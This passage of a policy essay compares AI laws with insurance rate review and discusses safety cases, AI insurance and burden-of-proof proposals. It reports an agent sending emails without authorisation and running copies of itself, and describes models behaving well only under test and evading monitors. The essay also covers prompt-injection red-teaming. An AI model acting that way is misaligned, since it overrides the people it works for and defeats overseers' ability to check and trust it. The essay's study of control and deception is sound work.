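SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A developer could report a 5 percent yearly chance of one and still release the model without breaching the law, if its own framework allowed it.

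A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore has to prove that a developer's claim was false, whereas a California insurer has to prove that its rate is sound. It would be hard to punish a developer for an optimistic estimate based on little evidence.

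SB 53 puts a burden of proof on developers in whistleblower cases. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. That is a higher standard than California applies to insurance rates, and developers have less to prove when they release a model.

The law covers internal use more clearly than the EU's does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, and the office has no power to reject them.

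Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. The summer's break-ins at other organisations probably didn't qualify. The EU's Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

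A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules while government bodies check what companies claim. That aim is sensible when so little is known, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use the same tests or units, so the state may collect years of reports that it can't compare. Insurance regulators can compare filings because all insurers count claims and premiums.

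New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor, who signed the act in December 2025, dropped that ban and brought the act close to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its oversight office will sit in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers and approves some of their rates, but the office will not approve models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

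### Certifying auditors before requiring audits

In 2026, California also passed two laws on independent checks. The governor's office called them the nation's first standards for third-party audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* notes that they create a certification scheme for auditors but don't yet ban or audit any model. The registry of auditors doesn't have to be fully operational until 1 January 2029.

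Starting with the auditors makes some sense. Insurance regulators can rely on an actuary's signature partly because a profession already decides who is qualified and disciplines members who do bad work. AI auditing has no such profession, and establishing one would take a long time compared with how long an AI model stays in use. A certified auditor also needs a claim to check, and a developer that has promised little can easily pass an honest audit.

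### How a safety case works

The detailed justification that the EU's Code requires is close to a safety case. Engineers usually build one from a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Take the earlier claim that a coding agent with a monitor will copy passwords out of a company's network in no more than one task in 100,000. Suppose tests show that the agent tries to do so in one task in 1,000, and that the monitor stops 99 percent of attempts. The developer argues:

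0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

The conclusion could be wrong even if both test results are correct. If the agent disguises many of its real attempts and the monitor catches only 59 percent of them, the rate of undetected attempts is about 41 in 100,000. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the attempts in the test resemble the real ones, so a reviewer has to examine the argument as well as the data.

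Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Testers failed to bring out its full abilities |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it | The model or an attacker finds a way around them |
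| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | It behaves well only when it suspects a test |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers share its flaws |

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and GovAI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks later that year. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even with good tools and skilled prompting. In January 2025, researchers from the institute and elsewhere sketched a control argument. A team of testers tries to make the model defeat its safeguards in a simulated deployment, and the developer argues that the deployed model would do no better.

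The argument that a model is unable to cause a harm is the simplest to test, but it stops working as models improve. Once Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, it could no longer use that argument for that risk. It had to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model would refuse, and both depend on how the model and its attackers behave.

### From claim to evidence in a developer's report

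Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, shows what a developer's safety case looks like. Anthropic wrote it under its own safety policy, and no regulator had to accept it before the model's release.

Anthropic's main claim is that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. To support this, it argues that the model probably has no dangerous, consistent goals, that the model couldn't hide such goals well enough to invalidate the tests, and that monitoring and security would catch some of what remained. It then goes through specific ways the model could cause harm, such as sabotaging safety research or running copies of itself without permission.

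The claim about goals rests on simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internal states, and observation of its use inside the company. To check the claim about concealment, testers gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, then looked at whether a monitor noticed the harmful one. Anthropic also disclosed unfavourable evidence. When operating a computer, the model was sometimes too eager to finish a task, and it sent emails without authorisation.

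The main strength of this structure is that a catastrophe should require more than one of the smaller claims to fail. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model has dangerous goals and a 5 percent chance that monitoring would miss the resulting behaviour. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25 percent. But if a model with such goals would also be good at evading monitors, the chance could be as high as 5 percent. Separately written flight programs raised the same problem, because their failures might not be independent either.

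METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened some of the evidence. That weakness could undermine the claims about both goals and concealment.

The wording of the main claim also makes it hard to test. An actuary can compare a predicted loss of $600 a house with later insurance claims, but a reviewer can't tell from "very low" how many incidents, or what kind, would show that Anthropic was wrong.

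### AI rules beside insurance rules

The table compares the main AI rules with the three kinds of insurance review.

| Rules | What the firm must show | Who checks | Approval before use? | Numerical standard? | Does it expire? | If the firm falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California rate filing | More likely than not, the rate is not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | Insurance department; consumers can request a hearing | Yes, though missed deadlines can bring automatic approval | No fixed limit, but the rate must fit estimated costs | No fixed date; Florida requires yearly filings | The insurer can't use the rate |
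| Florida hurricane review | Substantive evidence that the model meets all 38 standards | Expert team, then a commission's vote | Yes | For simulation error, not for overall accuracy | Yes, in November 2029 under the 2025 standards | Insurers can't base rates on the model |
| Solvency II internal model | The model passes six tests | Insurance supervisor | Yes | 99.5 percent over one year | No fixed date; major changes need permission | Standard formula; in the UK, possibly extra capital or limits on use |
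| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria | AI Office; usually outside evaluators | No | No | No, but the most capable models usually need six-monthly updates | The Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose fines |
| California SB 53 | It has published its framework and risk summaries, and follows the framework | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No | No limit on risk | No, but yearly review of the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
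| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No limit on risk | No acceptance to expire | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three AI laws limits the probability of harm or requires a regulator's approval before use, so there is no approval that could expire. The EU comes closest to imposing a burden of proof, because its Code requires a developer to justify each release and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

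The table also shows that insurance regulators have a fallback when a firm fails to justify its model or rate. An insurer without an approved capital model uses the standard formula, and an insurer whose new rate is rejected can usually keep charging the old rate. An AI regulator has no standard formula for a model's risk. It could require the developer to keep offering the previous model, but that works only if the previous model is still safe enough. The developer may also already be using the new model internally.

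## What insurers' own pricing of AI risk shows

An insurer that covers an AI system loses money if it underestimates the risk, so its prices could be a useful check on a developer's own safety claims. But in 2025 and 2026, many large insurers moved to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, despite demand for cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. This demand gives insurers good reason to price AI risk if they can justify a price from data.

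### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently, most liability policies didn't mention AI. If a chatbot's bad advice led to an injury, the insurer might have had to pay even though the premium made no allowance for that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for AI agents and would gain if more companies bought it.

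In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from cover. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content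 came from AI.

Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted no state filings of AI exclusions in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The count does not establish that thousands of policies contain the exclusion, as that headline claims, because a filing shows only that an insurer may use an exclusion in a state. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80 percent of the forms.

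AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. That prediction gives insurers a reason to avoid the risk but doesn't measure it. The risk is hard to measure from past claims because the number of claims is changing so fast. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 137 percent from 2024 to 2025, so an insurer that assumed 2025 would match 2024 would have expected only 42 percent of the actual suits. Driverless cars are an exception because Waymo's claims could be compared with a large record of human driving.

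Insurers also worry about many losses occurring at once. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) notes that insurers never priced this risk into traditional premiums.

The exclusions suggest that insurers can't yet justify including AI in the price of a general policy. They are weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because an insurer has reason to exclude even a modest risk if it hasn't charged for it. Insurers also have a commercial motive for the exclusions, since Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost.

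### What specialist policies cover

Some insurers sell AI cover, as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Trout and colleagues found limits of up to $50 million for failures such as false outputs, data leaks and copyright infringement. They describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments.

New sellers keep entering the AI insurance market. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) announced a policy for businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. The startup Harbor plans to monitor a client's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). But Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*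 that most companies haven't bought an AI-specific policy.

The event that triggers payment matters as much as the limit. Insurance Business' *AI is the next cyber* describes a policy from the specialist Armilla and the insurer Chaucer for "mechanical underperformance", and Lloyd's-backed cover that pays for a decline in performance rather than a one-off mistake. Suppose a tool answers 95 percent of questions correctly when the policy begins. A fall to 85 percent could trigger a payment, but a costly error while the tool is still at 95 percent might not. The insurer needs to predict how much the tool will deteriorate, which is easier than predicting all the harm it will do, so a tool that was dangerous from the start and never got worse could be cheap to insure.

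Even the losses that insurers pay are hard to collect into one record. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) covers a report in which the insurer AXA XL lists a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output and an outage at an AI provider, and says that each would involve different policies.

### AIUC-1 and prices based on tests

Because claims data is scarce, AIUC tests the systems. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for companies that build or use AI agents, and updates it every quarter. To be certified, a company must have specified safeguards and reach set scores in tests that are repeated quarterly. The safeguards against false outputs include citations that users can see and filters that check answers against source material. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, also requires reliability testing but sets no scores.

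AIUC-1 covers security, safety and reliability in business use, but it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certified agent could therefore still fail because of a flaw in a model that thousands of other agents also use.

Trout and colleagues propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data" in a pricing formula:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

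Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure on each task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust for the system's design, the industry and the danger of many claims at once. Suppose an agent performs 2 million tasks a year, fails once in 100,000 tasks, and each failure costs $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000. With adjustments of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and a 10 percent profit margin, the premium is $180,000. If the insurer grows more worried about simultaneous claims and raises the last adjustment to 3, the premium doubles to $360,000, even though the agent's failure rate has not changed.

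A premium based on the developer's test results isn't independent evidence about the agent. If those tests miss disguised failures, the insurer's estimate will miss them too, unless the insurer does its own testing. A regulator that counted both the test results and the low premium in the developer's favour would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Surplus lines

US insurers normally need a licence from each state where they sell, and must follow that state's rules on rates and policy wording. The main exception is the surplus lines market, where insurers without a state licence can cover unusual risks that licensed insurers won't take, selling through specially licensed brokers. States generally don't review these insurers' prices, and state guaranty funds generally don't protect their customers if an insurer fails.

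Armilla tells customers that its products come from surplus lines insurers, which a state's insurance department generally doesn't license or supervise. Trades Coverage found no licensed insurer selling a standalone replacement for the cover that contractors were losing.

Much specialist AI cover may therefore escape the rules on actuarial justification, but there appears to be no published total. Trout and colleagues want the NAIC to collect the number of AI policies, their premiums and their losses, as it already does for cyber insurance. For now, outsiders can count the exclusions, because licensed insurers have to file them, but can't see how surplus lines insurers justify their prices for AI cover.

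### The nuclear precedent

Some researchers think insurers could reduce AI risk as well as price it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance can make a company less careful, since someone else pays for part of the damage. But an insurer can also inspect the company, charge it more for bad practices or refuse to cover it. Insurance reduces harm overall when these measures prevent more harm than the company's reduced care causes.

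Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. Insurers had to price reactor accidents before there had been enough of them to calculate a rate, so they used causal modelling, which estimates the chance of each way a plant could fail. The scenario models of AI-assisted hacking take a similar approach. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the period estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. If both figures cover the same kind of incident, 100 reactors would have one every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's.

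Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear insurers pool their capacity to cover harm to the public and also send engineers to inspect reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators set up their own inspection body, which every member of the industry's mutual insurer must join. It once forced out a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by showing the utility's board and the government regulator warnings that had gone unheeded. Serious incidents became much rarer, but government regulation also tightened after the accident, so the decline can't all be attributed to insurance.

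Trout wants to apply the model to AI. Developers would be liable for defined catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance. The premium would make them pay now for an uncertain future loss. This should help because the developers that most underestimate the danger may otherwise get ahead. The 2025 article recommends covering only catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. It also recommends barring developers from using their own captive insurers, which life insurers have used to get around reserve rules. Trout doesn't expect such a specialised insurer or mutual to emerge without a legal mandate.

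### The limits of regulation by insurance

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, a 2022 law article by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argues, in Trout's summary, that insurers often fail to make their customers safer because monitoring is expensive and competitors can copy any safety advice they pay to develop. Strict insurers may lose customers, and lenient ones can gain market share by charging too little. Some insurers help customers hide information or reduce safety to a formality.

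Trout replies that these problems would largely disappear if developers had to buy insurance from a single pool. That is plausible, but a pool without competitors could overcharge or become complacent. One of Trout's remedies is to regulate its premiums. The regulator would then have to decide whether the pool's estimate of catastrophic AI risk was justified, which is the question that insurance was supposed to help regulators answer.

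A larger problem is that a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. The company has no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth it for society.

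Compulsory insurance only partly closes this gap. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. With a $200 billion cap, the expected payout in this example is $200 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. Even that much cover may not be available, since Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually none for catastrophes above $50 billion. Governments would have to cover the rest, and a government that charged too little for its share would again weaken developers' incentive to be careful.

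Cyber insurance is in some ways a closer comparison than nuclear power, because software changes quickly and many companies share the same systems, but its record is much less encouraging. Insurers competing for customers were slow to insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, and a surge in ransomware drove premiums up abruptly in 2020 and 2021. The lower prices before the surge reflected competition as well as risk. For businesses that have it, cyber insurance covers only 28 percent of the losses in an average breach. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers can avoid these failures by sharing incident data and agreeing on minimum standards, but they acknowledge that insurers usually prefer to keep valuable data to themselves.

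A mandate could also produce misleading prices at first. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that insurers with little information would sort developers into a few broad groups. If one developer's expected losses are $2 million a year and another's are $10 million, and both pay $6 million, the safer one subsidises the riskier one. Both could also advertise their insurance as proof that they are safe.

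### What a premium can tell a safety regulator

An insurer bases its price on what it might have to pay, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and a separate 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The table shows what happens if the chance of the larger loss doubles.

| Chance of a $1 billion loss | Expected harm per year | Expected payout with a $50 million limit | Expected payout with a $1 million limit |
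| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $1.01 million | $60,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.2% | $2.01 million | $110,000 | $12,000 |

The expected harm almost doubles, but the payout under the smaller policy rises by only 9 percent. A regulator watching that premium could easily miss the change. If the policy excluded whatever caused the $1 billion loss, the premium wouldn't change.

Liability premiums also depend on what people can sue for. Patent and copyright claims made up 23 percent of the AI lawsuits in the Gallagher study, so a court ruling on copyright could raise a developer's premium even if its models were no more dangerous than before. Harm that nobody can prove in court may not affect the premium.

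Comparing how an insurer treats similar agents is more useful than looking at a single price. If an insurer offers the same limit and exclusions for two versions of an agent but charges much less for the second, it probably has some reason to think the second is less likely to produce claims. If it refuses to cover an agent that handles passwords but covers similar agents that don't, that would also be worth investigating. In either case, the regulator would learn more from the insurer's test results, inspection reports and claims records than from the premium.

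## Designing a burden of proof for AI: proposals, a worked filing and objections

An insurer's price reflects only what the insurer might have to pay, so a regulator that wants evidence about larger harms has to get it from the developer. Researchers have proposed rules that would require developers to provide such evidence since at least 2023, and in November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each asked for a version. The proposals differ over who sets the limit, and most leave open who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

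### Proposals from researchers

*Taking control* (2023) proposed banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer could show that its system was safe, well understood and controllable. It also conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". California's SB 1047 began with a similar rule, quoted in *Safety Cases* (2024), that required a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities, but the final bill did not use that phrase.

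*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) argues that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. It proposes that governments write requirements in advance that would tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains in more detail how such a rule could work. The regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to present evidence that the risks stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Besides test results, the regulator could ask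 for evidence about the model's internals and training and about the developer's security and emergency planning.

They suggest that examiners check the evidence about internals by training two models to give the same outputs, one of which follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. The developer then has to tell the two apart using only their internals. A developer that guessed would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten pairs right. Passing would show that the developer's tools detect the kind of deception the examiners built in, though perhaps not other kinds.

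In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee, and that tests alone can't supply one. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's example of simple testing is a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate of probably less than one in a million miles. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence in that rate would take three million miles without an intervention, and the result could still stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around the cars.

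Their alternative has three parts: a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, a "world model" that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system satisfies the statement under that model. For an office agent, the statement might forbid sending a customer list outside the company. The world model would describe what each command does to the company's files and email, and the verifier would check a proof that no sequence of permitted commands breaks the rule. If the world model omits a shared folder that outsiders can open, the agent can leak the list even though the proof is valid. An accurate world model is difficult to build for one office, and far harder for a system whose actions could affect a whole society.

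### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for frontier AI legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the details. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

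The other two principles concern speed. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei would rather block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards than cap computing power, because blocking them rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh considers the result close to a licence to train.

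Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Read literally, this puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have to prove that the risk is unacceptable. The capability thresholds come closer to a rate filing, because a developer that reached one would have to produce the safeguards. The burden of proof would decide cases like the trial of AI help in the laboratory, where the data were too weak for either side to prove its claim. A bill based on the plan would therefore have to specify which side bears the burden.

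Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would have AI developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and require them to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers more clearly than Amodei's does, but it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

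Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint about an essay Amodei published in September, which compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The November plan's power to block models partly answers this, provided Congress enacts it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but considers even Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". A law that based its limits on the best current practice would have the same problem.

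### Borrowing from actuaries

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear power, aviation and other engineering industries, and few seem to draw directly on actuarial standards. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) comes closest, with a control layer between an AI agent and the systems it works on. Before each action with outside effects, the layer prices the action's risk relative to a safe default and checks that price against a fixed reserve of capital. For example, if an agent tries to delete a database table and the layer prices the extra risk at $400 when the reserve has $300 left, it blocks the deletion.

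In live tests with three AI models on two database tasks, the layer prevented losses when the reserve was small. The layer applies actuarial ideas to controlling an agent, but a regulator would still need a way to judge whether $400 was a sound estimate. A filing modelled on insurance practice would address this.

### An invented filing for an office agent

In this invented example, a developer called Larch wants to sell version 3 of an agent that handles email, calendars and documents for office staff. Larch claims that the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 100,000. It defines an unauthorised action as opening, changing, sending or deleting anything that neither the user's instructions nor the customer's written policy allows. The filing specifies the model version, its permissions, its monitor and the kinds of customer it will serve. Larch needs prior approval,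 so it can't sell the agent for unsupervised use until the regulator accepts the claim.

Larch needs about 300,000 representative tasks with no failure, by the zero-failure bound, or about 474,000 with one. It has to choose a plan before it starts, because if it could run 300,000 tasks and extend the test only after seeing a failure, an agent exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

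| Agent's true failure rate | Chance of passing with 300,000 tasks and no failures allowed | Chance of passing with 474,000 tasks and one failure allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 92% |

An agent twice as safe as Larch claims would usually fail either test. This is a drawback of giving Larch the burden of proof, and Larch can make failure less likely by testing more or by building a safer agent.

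Larch draws its tasks at random from the work of customers who have agreed to share it, and runs them in copies of the customers' systems, where a mistake harms nobody. If it writes 100 variants of each task, and results among the variants have a correlation of just 0.01, it needs roughly twice as many tasks. It also needs more if its scorer misses violations, which an outside evaluator checks by planting some in the test records. If the scorer finds only 90 percent of them, the requirement for a clean test rises from 300,000 tasks to about 333,000.

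Random tasks will rarely include a determined attacker, so Larch also pays a team to try to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in emails and documents. This test doesn't produce a failure rate, but if the team finds a trick that works reliably, the regulator rejects the filing until Larch has fixed the vulnerability.

Version 2 of the agent completed one million audited tasks without an unauthorised action. The regulator counts each of these as a tenth of a new task, a weight it bases on how much failure rates changed between earlier versions. Version 2 contributes 100,000 tasks, so Larch needs 200,000 new ones if its scorer misses nothing. The regulator caps the credit at a third of the required total because, at a weight of three tenths, the old record would satisfy the whole requirement and Larch could release version 3 untested.

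The regulator chooses the outside evaluator and pays it from a levy on developers. The evaluator runs 30,000 tasks that Larch has never seen. Finding no failures can't confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000, but if the true rate were ten times higher, the evaluator would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The evaluator also compares the filing with a register of every test Larch has run, which makes it harder for Larch to leave out bad results.

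Approval lasts six months. Larch must file again sooner if it retrains the model, gives the agent a new tool or permission, or sells the agent to a new kind of customer. A small change, such as a reworded standing instruction, requires only a rerun of 30,000 tasks, much as Florida treats small differences in hurricane models more leniently than large ones. The regulator also monitors the agent in use. If customers run 50,000 tasks a day, an agent at the limit will average 15 unauthorised actions in 30 days. Such an agent would reach 25 or more by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so 25 confirmed cases within 30 days suspend the approval.

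Now suppose Larch chose the plan that allows no failures, and version 3 fails twice. Over the equivalent of 300,000 tasks, the best estimate is one failure in 150,000, which is within the limit, but the 95 percent upper bound is about one in 48,000, which is over it. Larch loses because it had to prove that the failure rate was within the limit. It can still sell a restricted version that drafts emails and proposes changes for a person to approve, or keep selling version 2 until its approval expires.

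### The same form for a catastrophe

Suppose another developer claims that releasing its model raises the annual chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people by less than 1 in 100,000. This is the example limit from Wasil and colleagues, with the one-year period added because theirs doesn't specify one.

| Part of the filing | What happens with the catastrophe claim | Does it work? |
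| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The developer can write it down, but the figure depends on what attackers would have done without the model | Partly |
| Test record | Nobody can run trials in which a failure is a catastrophe, so testers can examine only the earlier stages of an attack | No |
| Earlier versions' record | If ten models were each in use for two years without an attack, the upper bound would still be about 14 percent per model per year | No |
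| Outside check | Evaluators can test safeguards and security, but can't check the probability | Partly |
| Expiry date | The regulator can set one | Yes |
| New filing after a change | It can cover changes to the model, but the risk also rises if laboratory equipment gets cheaper | Partly |
| Restricted use | The developer can limit biological work to vetted users, which doesn't help if someone steals the model | Partly |

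*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts Berliner's 1982 list of criteria for insurable risks. Its criteria include random losses, assessable probability and severity, and a bounded maximum loss. Larch's claim roughly meets all three, but the catastrophe claim meets none, because an attacker chooses when to strike, there is no record from which to estimate the probability, and the number of deaths has no obvious ceiling.

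The developer can prove smaller claims. For example, if its safeguards stop all 300 dangerous requests in a test, it can say with 95 percent confidence that they stop at least 99 percent of similar requests. But getting from there to 1 in 100,000 requires estimates of how many people will try, how persistent they will be and what else they need, and most of those estimates are judgements. A regulator could base restrictions on the smaller claims without accepting the 1 in 100,000 figure.

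### No loss history, and models that notice tests

Trout and colleagues object that frontier AI changes too fast, and does too many different things, for conventional actuarial methods. Models fitted to past losses would always lag behind. Larch's filing avoids much of this problem, because Larch creates a record by testing the version it wants to sell. Nobody can create such a record for catastrophes. Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to estimate the risk, and that even a crude estimate helps if it makes developers consider future costs that they would otherwise play down. This is a good argument for charging developers a premium or a levy, though a crude estimate can't prove that a model's risk is below a limit.

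A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and its results on those tests may not carry over to real use. If Larch's agent recognised 90 percent of its tests, Larch would need about three million tasks to get 300,000 unrecognised ones. At $2 a task, the cost would rise from $600,000 to $6 million.

For some actions, Larch could make its claim about a simpler component instead. If a small access-control program blocks every email to an outside address, engineers can check that program line by line, and it doesn't matter whether the agent has noticed a test. But many customers need to email outsiders, and most unauthorised actions are harder to define than this one.

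### Releases faster than review

Florida takes most of a year to review a hurricane model, and some AI models would be obsolete by then. But the tests can be quick. If a task takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of Larch's agent can finish 200,000 tasks in about 33 hours. A regulator could approve the testing method in advance and then check only the results for each new version. It would also need a rule that the restrictions stay in place if it misses a deadline, since California's automatic approvals can let a rate take effect untested.

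The waiting period in Amodei's plan would give reviewers some time before a model helps build its successor. Sixty to 90 days might be enough to check a filing like Larch's. Stanton reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which is probably too short.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues against demanding too much rigour early on. When companies release products early and then improve them, their risk management will often be poorly explained and justified at first. Critics might do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. This approach suits mistakes that a developer can correct after release, but it suits downloadable models less well because the developer can't recall the copies.

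### Scarce expertise in government

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes requiring developers to demonstrate safety, but acknowledges that governments would need to build the capacity to evaluate what developers submit.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer reduces the regulator's work, because reviewers only have to find a serious gap in the developer's evidence instead of building their own estimate of the risk. They will still miss gaps if they don't understand the evidence. Amodei's proposal to license outside testers would bring in more experts, but the agency would need enough of its own to judge the testers' work. Even Florida's long-established commission has been short of experts.

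### False precision

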